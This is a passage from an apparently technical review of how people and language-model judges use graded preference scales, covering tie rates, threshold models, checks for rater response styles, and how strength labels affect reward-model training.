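Measuring such habits requires many judgments from each rater and a record of who gave them. MultiPref comes close, with 189 people who labelled about 225 pairs each, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). If a rater reports ties a quarter of the time, 225 judgments are enough to estimate that rate to within about six percentage points. The roughly 1,000 raters of HelpSteer2 labelled about 75 examples each, which would widen the margin to about ten points. With that margin, an analyst could detect a difference as large as the one in PPAINT, but not a small one.

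Many datasets lack the records needed to compare groups of raters. Jha examined four datasets and found that two could not be used for this. In PRISM, each conversation had only one participant, so no two raters judged the same responses. The HelpSteer2 release that Jha examined contained only combined scores and did not identify the raters.

For HelpSteer3, as for HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair. If four raters reported 1, 1, 2 and 3, the rule would discard the 3, whether that rater had misread the answers or had seen the same advantage as the others but used "much better" more freely. The final labels therefore make raters look more alike than they were. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports evidence that the remaining strength ratings still help predict another rater's choice.

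Even complete records don't measure habit alone, because raters who receive closer pairs should report more ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models in Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes. Pairs whose decisive votes were more lopsided had lower tie rates (correlation −0.575). This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that closeness in the rankings had almost no relation to ties, possibly because question difficulty strongly affects any single vote but much of this effect averages out over hundreds of votes on the same two models. Either way, two raters' tie rates are comparable only if they judged the same pairs or very similar ones.

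### Language models as raters

Language models, which developers often use as raters, differ considerably in how often they report ties on the same pairs. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), GPT-4o reported a tie in 32% of comparisons between simulated interviews, and Llama 3.3 in 17%. The two models' labels matched in 30.5% to 76.5% of cases, depending on which interview generators they were comparing. When the researchers counted a tie from either model as agreement, the figures rose to between 86.5% and 99%.

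That rule makes agreement easy to reach. Two raters with these tie rates who reported ties independently and otherwise picked sides at random would agree 72% of the time. It is fairer to count only the comparisons in which both raters choose a side. *MindTailor* (2026) does this for three models that compared replies from emotional-support chatbots. Any two of the models gave the same label 66% to 76% of the time, and chose the same side 82% to 91% of the time when neither reported a tie. The paper cites similar figures for people from earlier work, 63% with ties and 81% without. But excluding ties also removes many of the closest comparisons, so agreement would rise somewhat even if the models used ties identically.

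How often a model rates two answers as equal depends heavily on whether it scores them separately or compares them directly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score answers separately from 0 to 100, and about 67% of pairs received equal scores. When the same model compared the two answers directly in 7,000 pairs, it almost always preferred one, even though it was allowed to report a tie. The number of points on a scale is therefore a poor guide to how finely a model will distinguish between answers.

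Models choose a side less consistently than the forced-choice research might suggest. Jha had three models judge MultiPref pairs twice, swapping the order of the answers, and they reversed their preference on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. The first two models both came from the Qwen family, so even a closely related model's behavior is not a reliable basis for predicting how a model will behave. In a separate check on 500 pairs, Jha changed only the output format, and one model gave the same label just 47.2% of the time. It switched from A to B on 146 pairs and from B to A on only 3, which is too one-sided to be ordinary noise.

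Other models report ties when a real difference exists. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared search results of different quality and reported ties in about 24% to more than 45% of cases, more often when the results were closer in quality. When they chose a result, every model was right more than 85% of the time. The paper attributes the ties to a failure to perceive the difference. But in the threshold model, a rater with poor perception and a narrow tie band would often choose the wrong result. A high tie rate with few errors therefore suggests a tie band that is wide compared with the noise.

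What a tie reveals about a model also depends on the pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses pairs whose answers have the same substance but differ in whether they include something that looks like a citation. A tie is the right answer for these pairs and means that the apparent citation did not affect the model's judgment. On pairs with a moderate difference in quality, a tie means that the model either missed the difference or detected it but still reported a tie. Two models could therefore have the same tie rate even though one reports ties mainly on equivalent answers and the other mainly on answers that differ in quality.

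## Telling a rater's scale habits from strong feelings and noise

A rater who often says "much better" may have low thresholds, but may instead feel strongly about the answers, perceive differences more consistently, or have happened to receive easier pairs. An analyst would want to correct for low thresholds but not to erase a strong preference. With the right data, the analyst can rule out some of these explanations, but cannot learn from any number of labels how strongly one person feels compared with another.

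### What the labels can separate

In the first section's model, all raters feel equally strongly about a given difference. To allow for differences between raters, we can write the strength of a rater's feelings as c, so that the rater perceives x = c·d + noise. The probability that x falls below a threshold is then σ((threshold − c·d)/s), and each category's probability is still the difference between two such values.

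Multiplying a rater's c, s and thresholds by the same positive number doesn't change how often they use each label. Suppose one rater has c = 2, s = 1 and a threshold of 1, and another has c = 1, s = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5. The expression inside σ is (1 − 2d)/1 for the first rater and (0.5 − d)/0.5 for the second, and both equal 1 − 2d. If the first rater's other thresholds are also twice the second's, both raters will have the same probability of using each label on any given pair, even though the first feels twice as strongly and is twice as noisy.

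We can therefore estimate only ratios from the labels. The ratio c/s determines how consistently a rater favours the better answer. If the rater has to pick a side, the probability of choosing A is σ(c·d/s), so at d = 1 a rater with c/s = 1 chooses A 73% of the time and a rater with c/s = 2 chooses it 88% of the time. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, ordinary choice data can carry information about the strength of preferences in this way. But a rater may be very consistent because of strong feelings or because of little noise.

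When the format allows ties, the calculation has to take them into account. Let L(p) be the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and let p_A and p_B be the shares of a rater's labels that favour A and B at either strength. For a pair with latent difference d, the logistic model gives:

- c·d/s = (L(p_A) − L(p_B))/2
- t/s = −(L(p_A) + L(p_B))/2

If p_A and p_B count only the "much better" labels, the second formula gives m/s instead. In the first section, where d = 1, the tie-prone rater favoured A in 50% of judgments and B in 12%. The log-odds are 0 and about −2, so c/s and t/s are both 1. The extreme rater's shares were 71% and 25%, which give the same c/s but a t/s of only 0.1. Few raters judge one pair often enough for this calculation, so a statistical model combines the evidence from many pairs.

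The table shows how the explanations differ. It starts with the moderate rater from the first section (c = 1, s = 1, t = 0.4, m = 1.5) and changes one feature at a time. The first two columns of figures are for a pair in which A is clearly better (d = 2), and the last two are for a pair of equally good answers (d = 0).

| Rater | "A much better", d = 2 | B preferred, d = 2 | Either "much better", d = 0 | Tie, d = 0 |
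|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Thresholds halved | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Feelings doubled | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Noise halved | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

All three changes make "much better" more common on the clear pair. Low thresholds also make it much more common on equal answers, and they don't help the rater avoid the worse answer. Less noise makes it rarer on equal answers, because the rater seldom imagines a large difference. Less noise makes "much better" more common only where c·d is above m. At d = 1, where c·d is below m, halving the noise would reduce the share of "A much better" from 38% to 27%.

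A rater whose noise and thresholds are both half the moderate rater's would produce exactly the same figures as the row for doubled feelings. So would the moderate rater if the clear pair had d = 4 instead of 2. Comparing raters on the same pairs can rule out the second explanation, but the labels can't rule out the first.

The same limit applies to other models. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) concerns questionnaires that measure an attitude with a single item, where an analyst can't separate how strongly the attitude affects the answer from how variable the answers are, and has to fix one of them. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (2024) estimates a separate noise level for each rater, but to do so it has to give all raters the same thresholds, which assumes that they have no scale habits. Even with that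 assumption, estimating the noise takes more than two categories.

The answers' scores also have no natural zero. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons reveal only the differences between scores (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### Comparing strength of feeling between people

Economists noticed this problem long before anyone rated chatbots. Narens and Luce (1983) quote William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that one mind might be "a thousand times" more susceptible than another. He argued that if the ratio were the same for every feeling, nobody could discover the difference.

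*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) gives an example in which the better option depends on how strongly people feel, even though their choices stay the same. In one group, 90% of people favour option a over option b and 10% oppose it. In a second group, 30% favour a and 70% oppose it. If each person gains or loses one unit of utility from a, the two group averages add up to 0.4, so a is better overall. If people in the second group feel three times as strongly, the total is −0.4 and b is better.

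Anyone who wants to add up preferences therefore has to assume something about how people compare with one another. One option is to assume everyone has the same noise, so that c/s measures strength of feeling directly. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, defend a version of this that goes back to Edgeworth in 1881. Their common unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. Its main advantage is that choices alone are enough to measure it. In rating data, however, using this unit would make a tired or hurried rater look like someone who cares less.

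The zero–one rule instead gives everyone the same range, with 0 for a person's worst option and 1 for their best. A person with mild preferences then counts as much as one with intense preferences. According to Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman argued in 1995 that this rule is unfair but is the only way to compare people's preferences. Weintraub rejects his arguments that it is the only way.

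*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends giving everyone's values the same variance, on the grounds that this most plausibly gives everyone an "equal say". This can give different results from the zero–one rule. Suppose one person thinks one of ten options is good and the other nine are equally bad, while another thinks five are equally good and five equally bad. The zero–one rule makes the gap between good and bad the same for both people, but equal variance makes it 1.67 times as large for the first, whose values would otherwise vary less.

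A fourth approach measures everyone's preferences in an external unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines a difference of t in anyone's utility as the value of t additional units of the same commodity. The paper does not claim that this captures what people literally feel. Whitfill and Slocum's question about how much raters would pay for the better answer similarly uses money as the unit. People can understand and answer such a question, but a rich rater may offer more than a poor rater who cares more about the improvement.

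None of these assumptions shows how strongly people feel. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* argues that a planner may put everyone on a scale from −1 to 1, but cannot then claim to maximise average utility in any meaningful sense. Choosing such a scale is a decision about how much weight each person should have.

An analyst who only wants to know which answers are better, and by how much, doesn't need to settle this question. Dividing a rater's thresholds by c puts them in units of d, and the data determine this ratio because t/c = (t/s)/(c/s). Both raters in the opening example have a threshold of 0.5 in these units, so their labels mean the same thing about the answers even if one rater cares twice as much.

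### Checks to run on the raters

The simplest check is to compare how often raters use each category on overlap pairs, which rules out differences caused by some raters receiving easier material. The standard error of a category's share p from n judgments is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a rater reports ties on 10 of 100 pairs, the standard error is 3 percentage points, and the true tie rate could easily be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 900 judgments. If two raters have true tie rates of 10% and 20%, each needs to judge about 200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

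Personal characteristics are a poor substitute for these judgments. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) used interactive sliders to measure how far apart people place neighbouring categories on a survey scale. Highly educated people placed the categories at the lower end slightly closer together, but most of the variation was unrelated to the demographic characteristics the study examined.

If raters' shares differ on the same pairs, repeat pairs can show whether consistency explains the difference. When a rater has to pick a side, the chance of picking the same one twice is σ(z)² + (1 − σ(z))², where z = c·d/s. At d = 1, this is 61% for a rater with c/s = 1 and 79% for one with c/s = 2. Telling two such raters apart with 80% probability would take about 100 repeats from each, far more than the 30 that each PPAINT expert judged. The repeats should include pairs with clear differences, because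 even an excellent rater will agree with themselves only half the time on equal answers. Repeats should also be spaced far enough apart that raters don't remember their first choice.

Identical or near-identical pairs measure thresholds more directly. At d = 0 the strength of feeling drops out of the formula, and the tie rate p depends only on t/s:

- p = 2σ(t/s) − 1, so t/s = ln((1 + p)/(1 − p))

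A tie rate of 10% on identical pairs gives t/s = 0.20, and the share of "much better" labels on those pairs gives m/s in the same way. A small set of pairs is not enough, because a rater whose true tie rate is 10% has a 12% chance of reporting no ties on 20 of them. A rater who sees two identical chatbot answers will also probably notice that they are identical, unlike someone tasting identical potato chips. Answers that differ only in wording are a better test, although some raters may have real preferences about the wording.

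Food researchers also compare consumers with an "identicality norm", the share of people who normally report a preference between identical samples of a product. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) shows that an earlier test based on this norm gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. An analyst who compares a rater with the group average should likewise allow for error in the average. Jeon and colleagues found that the norm also depends on how many "no preference" options the form offers.

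Repeat pairs can be misleading if the answers always appear in the same positions. A rater who always chose the answer on the left would agree with themselves every time. Swapping left and right on some of the repeats reveals this side bias. Let b be the amount that the left position adds to the perceived difference in favour of the answer shown there. If the rater has to pick a side, then:

- L(P(choose left when A is on the left)) = (b + c·d)/s
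- L(P(choose left when A is on the right)) = (b − c·d)/s

The average of the two log-odds is b/s, and half the difference between them is c·d/s. Suppose a rater chooses A 80% of the time when it is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. The rater then chooses the left answer 80% of the time in the first order and 40% in the second, so the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. The side bias b/s is therefore 0.49, and the real difference c·d/s is 0.90. This check would also have shown whether the PPAINT experts who often chose painting A favoured its position or the paintings shown there.

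Response times also offer evidence, because people tend to decide faster when they perceive a large difference. A quick "much better" therefore suggests a large perceived difference, while a slow one suggests a low threshold for choosing that rating. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) shows that an analyst who knew exactly how perceived differences translate into response times could recover the whole distribution of those differences. Without that knowledge, the times and answers identify only a combination of the distribution and how differences translate into times.

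Response time is also a weak signal of strong feeling in any single answer. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) reports an online survey that first asked a simple question, such as whether people were happy or unhappy, and then asked for a stronger or weaker version of the answer. People who chose the stronger version had answered the first question faster, but this explained only about half a percent of the variation in response times, according to the paper's appendix. Raters also take time to read, and may choose a label quickly because they always use it. Response times are therefore more useful when averaged over many judgments, or for spotting raters who answer too fast to have read anything.

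### Comparing a rater with simulated raters

A posterior predictive check combines much of this evidence. The analyst fits a model in which everyone uses the scale the same way, simulates each person's answers under that model, and looks for people whose real answers differ from the simulated ones. *Posterior predictive checks for the detection of extreme response style* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on questionnaires with four-point items.

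Their method uses a Bayesian model to produce thousands of plausible sets of values for the items' difficulty and the people's attitudes. The researchers simulate one complete dataset from each set. For each person, they calculate the share of simulated datasets in which that person gives more end answers than they really gave, counting ties as half. A result below 0.05 means the person used the ends of the scale more than the model can readily explain, and a result above 0.95 means they used them less.

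The same procedure would work for graded comparisons with a shared-threshold model. Suppose a rater said "much better" on 45 of 100 pairs. In 4,000 simulations of that rater on the same pairs, 6 produced more than 45 such labels and 4 produced exactly 45. Counting each exact match as half gives (6 + 2)/4,000, or 0.002, so the rater almost certainly doesn't fit the shared model.

Schoenmakers and colleagues found that the check wrongly flagged at most 6% of people without an unusual style, but with short questionnaires it detected only the most unusual styles. They measured style on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where positive values mean a preference for the ends of the response scale. With 12 items about one attitude, the check had an 80% chance of finding people only if they scored −2.5 or below, as fewer than one person in 100 does. With 24 items it could find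 people who scored −1.5 or below or 2 or above, and with 48 items those who scored −1 or below or 1.5 or above.

People who overuse the ends of the scale are harder to find because their habit can look like a strong attitude, a problem that also affects simple counts of end answers. Spreading the items over several unrelated attitudes helps here too. Four attitudes with six items each were enough to detect scores of 1.5 in either direction.

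Graded comparisons should have some of the same advantage if A is better in some pairs and B in others, because no single opinion can explain "much better" in both directions. But a rater with a high c/s would also use "much better" more than a shared model predicts. The analyst should therefore also check how often the rater makes the same choice when a pair is repeated, or how often they choose the answer that most others reject. A rater who uses more strong labels than predicted but is no more consistent than average probably has low thresholds.

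Schoenmakers and colleagues also applied the check to students' attitudes to reading in PISA 2009. The group-level check found a misfit in the use of end answers in all 74 countries. In Poland, one version of the individual check flagged 14% of students for using end answers unusually rarely and 7% for using them unusually often. With many raters, some flags will be false. If 4% of ordinary raters fail the check, checking 1,000 of them should produce about 40 false alarms.

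### Answers without a stable preference

All these checks assume that the rater has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often untrue of the human feedback used to train AI models. They examined two datasets in which people scored chatbot answers (PRISM) or the harmfulness of prompts (PluriHarms) from 0 to 100. When the same person scored two similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

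In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person had scored an identical answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The researchers judged that 25 of these cases were non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference. For example, one rater scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. In one of these, a rater was asked to score a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model and gave it 87 and 54, perhaps because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases suggested confusion about the task, and one seemed to be a real but unsettled view.

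These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. The classification also relied on their own view of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They considered a stable preference about greetings implausible, which helps explain why they classed every inconsistent score on generic content as a non-attitude.

A rater with a scale habit, such as low thresholds, gives the same perception the same label each time, so an analyst who knows the thresholds can recover information about the answers. In the threshold model, a non-attitude corresponds to c = 0. The labels then depend only on the thresholds and the noise, not on d, and no adjustment can recover a preference. With a constructed preference, the perceived difference changes with the wording or the situation. Repeating the same wording may not reveal this,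 so Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend testing reworded versions.

A scale habit also can't reverse the order of two items, because it only stretches or compresses the scale. In PluriHarms, the researchers identified four pairs of prompts in which one was clearly more harmful. In 31 of 392 cases (8%), a rater scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Noise or a different idea of harm could explain some of these reversals. Among prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

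Scale habits can still affect how inconsistent a rater looks. If someone keeps all their scores between 40 and 60, their repeat scores can never differ by more than 20 points, while someone who uses the whole scale may pass the 15-point limit after a small change of mind. This complicates one of the paper's main findings. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined judgments too permissive. But raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so scale habits may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower harm scores.

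The researchers accept that models with separate parameters for each rater could describe many of these patterns, but argue that the different causes need different treatment. For instance, they would exclude or give less weight to non-attitudes, and fix the task where people misunderstood it. They report inconsistencies even among raters who passed attention checks, so carelessness is not the whole explanation. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way produces better reward models.

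Consistency checks also don't detect when raters interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent but have different values of d for the same pair because they are judging different things. Giving each rater their own thresholds would not fix this. An analyst would have to ask raters how they understand the question, or look for kinds of answers on which groups of raters regularly disagree.

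## What goes wrong when everyone's categories are treated alike

The simplest way to analyse graded comparisons is to turn the labels into numbers and average them. On the five-point format, an analyst might count "A much better" as 2, "A slightly better" as 1, a tie as 0, and the corresponding labels for B as −2 and −1. Using the same values for every rater assumes that everyone means the same thing by each label. That assumption is wrong for the three raters from the first section, who perceive differences equally well but have different thresholds.

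### One gap, three scores

A rater's expected score on a pair is the value of each category multiplied by its probability, added up over the categories. At d = 1, with a noise scale of 1, the three raters' expected scores are:

- Moderate: 2(0.378) + 0.268 − 0.122 − 2(0.076) ≈ 0.75
- Extreme: 2(0.599) + 0.112 − 0.082 − 2(0.168) ≈ 0.89
- Tie-prone: 2(0.182) + 0.318 − 0.090 − 2(0.029) ≈ 0.53

The same calculation for any gap d simplifies to:

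- E(d) = σ(d − t) + σ(d − m) − σ(−d − t) − σ(−d − m)

Suppose the analyst uses the moderate rater's thresholds, t = 0.4 and m = 1.5, to interpret everyone's labels. Using the formula, the analyst would infer a gap of d = 1.21 from the extreme rater's average of 0.89 and a gap of d = 0.70 from the tie-prone rater's average of 0.53, although both judged a pair with a gap of 1.

A more sophisticated method can make the error worse. With the moderate rater's thresholds, maximum likelihood, which finds the gap that makes the observed labels most probable, would give about 1.59 for the extreme rater and 0.58 for the tie-prone one. One reason is that it gives the extreme rater's frequent "B much better" labels only slightly more weight as evidence for B than "B slightly better", whereas the average gives them twice as much.

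The table gives expected scores for other gaps.

| d | Moderate | Extreme | Tie-prone | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.49 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1.92 | 1.76 | 1.85 |

### Who judges which pair

If all three raters judge every pair, their average score puts the pairs in the right order, because each rater's expected score rises with d. The thresholds are symmetric, so the expected score is also zero when the answers are equal and has the right sign when they aren't. With asymmetric thresholds, a rater could give equal answers a positive score on average.

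The average doesn't preserve the relative sizes of the gaps. A gap of 4 gets an average score only 2.6 times that of a gap of 1, because no score can exceed 2. This compression would occur even if all raters had the same thresholds. It matters only when an analyst wants to know how much larger one gap is than another, rather than just which is larger.

When different raters judge different pairs, the scores can even put the pairs in the wrong order. Suppose the tie-prone rater judges a pair with a gap of d = 1 and the extreme rater judges one with d = 0.7. Their expected scores are 0.53 and 0.65, so the smaller gap looks larger. This happens whenever the extreme rater's pair has a gap between about 0.57 and 1. Collecting more labels from the same two raters would make the analyst more confident in the wrong order.

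Random assignment largely prevents this. If each pair goes to one of the three raters at random, the differences between their expected scores at d = 1 account for only about 1% of the variance in a single label, and rater noise accounts for the rest. The differences matter more when the choice of rater depends on the material, as in PPAINT, where a separate panel judged each category of painting. If an extreme rater judged several hundred pairs in one category and a tie-prone rater judged several hundred similar pairs in another, most of the noise would average out, but the difference between their expected scores (0.89 and 0.53) would remain.

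### Unequal weight in a sum

Adding up label scores gives more influence to raters who use the strong labels freely. Suppose the moderate and tie-prone raters both perceive a difference of 1.2 in favour of A, and the extreme rater perceives 0.7 in favour of B. The first two each report "A slightly better", and the extreme rater reports "B much better". Their scores of 1, 1 and −2 sum to zero, although two of the three raters favour A and the average perceived difference is 0.57 in favour of A.

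The result also depends on the values the analyst chose. A would win if "much better" counted as 1.5, but B would win if it counted as 3. The labels don't determine which value is right. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that an analyst could replace the ratings 1 to 5 with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information, since only their order has meaning. They cite work by Liddell and Kruschke showing that methods that assume even spacing can produce false findings, miss real ones, and reverse the order of two groups' averages. In a sample of 94 papers on human–computer interaction from 2024, Syiem and Velloso found that only 10 of 594 analyses of ordered data used cumulative link models, the family that includes the threshold model.

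Unequal weight does less harm when the raters perceive the same gap between two answers. On a pair of equal answers, the extreme rater contributes 52% of the random variation in the three raters' total, and the tie-prone rater contributes 17%. For closely matched answers, the ideal weights would count the tie-prone rater's scores about 1.7 times as heavily as the extreme rater's. But a plain sum needs only about 5% more judgments to match the precision of the ideal weights, because the extreme rater's scores also respond more strongly to a real difference. Unequal weight does more harm when raters truly disagree, because the sum then gives some people's preferences more weight than others'.

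### False differences between groups

If one group of raters uses the scale like the extreme rater and another like the tie-prone rater, the first will seem to prefer the better answer more strongly. The difference between their expected scores is 0 at d = 0, 0.36 at d = 1 and 0.44 at d = 2, then shrinks to 0.16 at d = 4 as both groups approach the top of the scale. When B is better, the difference has the same size but the opposite sign, so the groups' averages over many pairs can look alike if A and B are better equally often.

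Questionnaire scores show a similar pattern. *Measurement and control of bias in patient reported outcomes* estimated how extreme response style affects total scores on a neuroticism questionnaire with five-point items. The bias was zero for people whose expected answers averaged close to the midpoint. People with an extreme style scored too high above that level because they chose more 4s and 5s, and too low below it because they chose more 1s and 2s.

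A difference in how men and women use a rating scale can look like a difference in opinion. *Response Styles in Survey Research* (Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas) describes a study of passive leadership by Moors (2012). Earlier research had typically found gender differences in passive leadership. Moors found that women used the highest and lowest categories more than men did, and that the relationship between gender and leadership style was spurious once the analysis accounted for this.

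Raters of chatbot answers can differ in the same way. In MultiPref, most of the disagreements between crowdworkers and experts were over ties. If an analyst converted those labels to scores, part of the difference between the groups' averages could come from how large a difference each group still calls a tie. But experts may also see differences that crowdworkers miss, so the labels alone don't show how much of the gap comes from habit.

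### How the labels enter reward models

Developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the chatbot answers that people prefer. Let g be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. In the standard method, based on the Bradley–Terry model, a judgment in favour of A adds −log σ(g) to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. This term falls as g rises, but it doesn't depend on how strongly the rater preferred A.

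For Llama 2 (2023), Meta added a fixed margin to the loss for each strength label. The loss for a judgment in favour of A becomes −log σ(g − μ), where μ is larger for stronger preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues report that Meta tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, the model has to score the two answers much further apart before the loss becomes small.

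A rater's choice of label therefore changes what the model learns from the same perceived difference. As in the first section, the three raters each give a different label to a perceived difference of 0.8. Suppose the margin μ is 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", and the current g is 1. A judgment pushes g upward with strength 1 − σ(g − μ), which is 0.88 for the extreme rater's "much better" and 0.50 for the moderate rater's "slightly better". If the developer discards ties, the tie-prone rater's judgment has no effect.

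Over many judgments, these differences partly cancel out. At d = 1, with the same margins and ties left out, the loss is lowest when g is 3.4 for the extreme rater's labels, 3.2 for the moderate rater's and 3.1 for the tie-prone rater's. Without margins, the values are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, so the order reverses. The tie-prone rater records many close calls as ties, so the remaining labels favour A more consistently, which raises g. Margins raise g more for the extreme rater, who uses "much better" most often. In this example, margins bring the three raters' values closer together but make all the gaps about three times too large. The balance would differ at other values of d or with other margins.

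Developers have used strength labels in other ways, which also affect raters unequally:

- **Scaling the loss.** The HelpSteer2 team multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. If "slightly better" counts once and "much better" twice, the extreme rater's average label at d = 1 has about twice the weight of the tie-prone rater's.
- **Discarding weak preferences.** According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the developers of Llama 3 collected four strengths, merged the top two and discarded the others. A rule that kept only "much better" would retain 77% of the extreme rater's labels at d = 1, 45% of the moderate rater's and 21% of the tie-prone rater's. The training data would then mostly reflect the preferences of people who use strong labels freely.
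- **Soft labels.** Some developers treat each label as a probability that A is better, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest.

Liu and colleagues study soft labels, which on a five-point scale might be 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Their theory assumes that the average label across the population equals the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers A. They compare this to the "wisdom of the crowd", in which individual errors cancel out.

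The assumption fails for the three raters. At d = 1, each perceives A as better 73% of the time, but their labels average 0.72 for the extreme rater, 0.69 for the moderate rater and 0.63 for the tie-prone rater. The overall average is 0.68. Adding more raters of the same kinds would not bring it closer to 0.73, because the gap comes from their thresholds, not from random errors. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. This would make their assumption more plausible if raters could follow the instruction.

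### Learning one set of thresholds for everyone

Afsharrad and colleagues train a reward model that learns the thresholds and the answers' scores together, rather than choosing margins or probabilities by hand. Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible under a shared-threshold model. Without a penalty on large thresholds, which they add, training can keep reducing the loss by scaling up all the scores and thresholds together.

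The researchers trained three language models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, for a total of twelve comparisons. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average score in seven, and a fixed-margin, scaled or soft-label method came first in four. A version that also learned its thresholds but used a different loss came first in the remaining one. The differences varied considerably between models. Llama trained on HelpSteer2 scored 84.3% on RewardBench with symmetric thresholds, against 80.2% with the best method that used hand-chosen values. For Zephyr, the scores were 76.8% and 80.7%. All the runs used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs.

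The learned thresholds helped more clearly with predicting strength. On 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs, the symmetric version predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The researchers also trained models with the older methods and fitted thresholds to their scores afterwards. The best of these models reached 16.1% and 48.7%. The exact-label results are all modest, since about 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs have a score of 0 and a model could match that rate by always predicting 0.

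The paper also reports that the symmetric version made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for a Bradley–Terry model trained without strength labels, and that its average error was 87% smaller. Unlike the number of errors, their average size depends on the scale of the scores. The penalty on thresholds keeps the new model's scores within a narrower range, which could explain much of the 87% reduction.

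Shared thresholds remove the need to guess what "much better" means on average, but they don't account for differences between raters. If an extreme rater supplies most of the labels for one kind of answer, the model can learn gaps that are too large for those answers, as in the maximum-likelihood calculation above.

In an experiment that seems to address this problem, Afsharrad and colleagues moved between 25% and 100% of the training labels by one level to represent raters who consistently apply the wrong thresholds. The average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic errors.

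But each label moved in a random direction, so a "slightly better" label was as likely to become stronger as weaker, whichever rater had given it. An extreme rater, by contrast, pushes labels away from the middle on every pair they judge. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates small random errors in strength, but not how well it tolerates raters with different styles. The score was also higher when all the labels had moved (84.6%) than when 75% had (80.8%). Extra errors are unlikely to have improved the model, so differences of a few points, including some of those between the training methods, may be due to chance.

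Neither of these papers measures how much differences in raters' styles harm a reward model. Liu and colleagues' two experiments varied the number of levels and the proportion of ties, not the raters' thresholds. A direct test would give simulated raters different thresholds while keeping the latent differences the same, train one model on their labels and another on labels from raters with identical thresholds, and compare the results. It would need to be run once with raters assigned to pairs at random and once with raters assigned by topic, because the calculations above suggest that the harm depends heavily on which raters judge which pairs.

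### How large the bias is in practice

The available measurements come mainly from questionnaires and vary widely. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe a striking case from Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), who studied how concern about health, quality and the environment relates to ethnocentrism, a preference for one's own country's products. Correcting for response styles reduced the correlation between concern about health and concern about quality from 0.40 to 0.20. The correlation between concern about health and ethnocentrism had no obvious explanation, and it fell from 0.28 to 0.02.

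These figures overstate what to expect from graded comparisons if part of the correction was for acquiescence. People who tend to agree with everything score high on both questionnaires, which makes the two sets of scores correlate. In a graded comparison, the closest equivalent is a habit of favouring one position, which the developer can cancel out by swapping the order of the answers.

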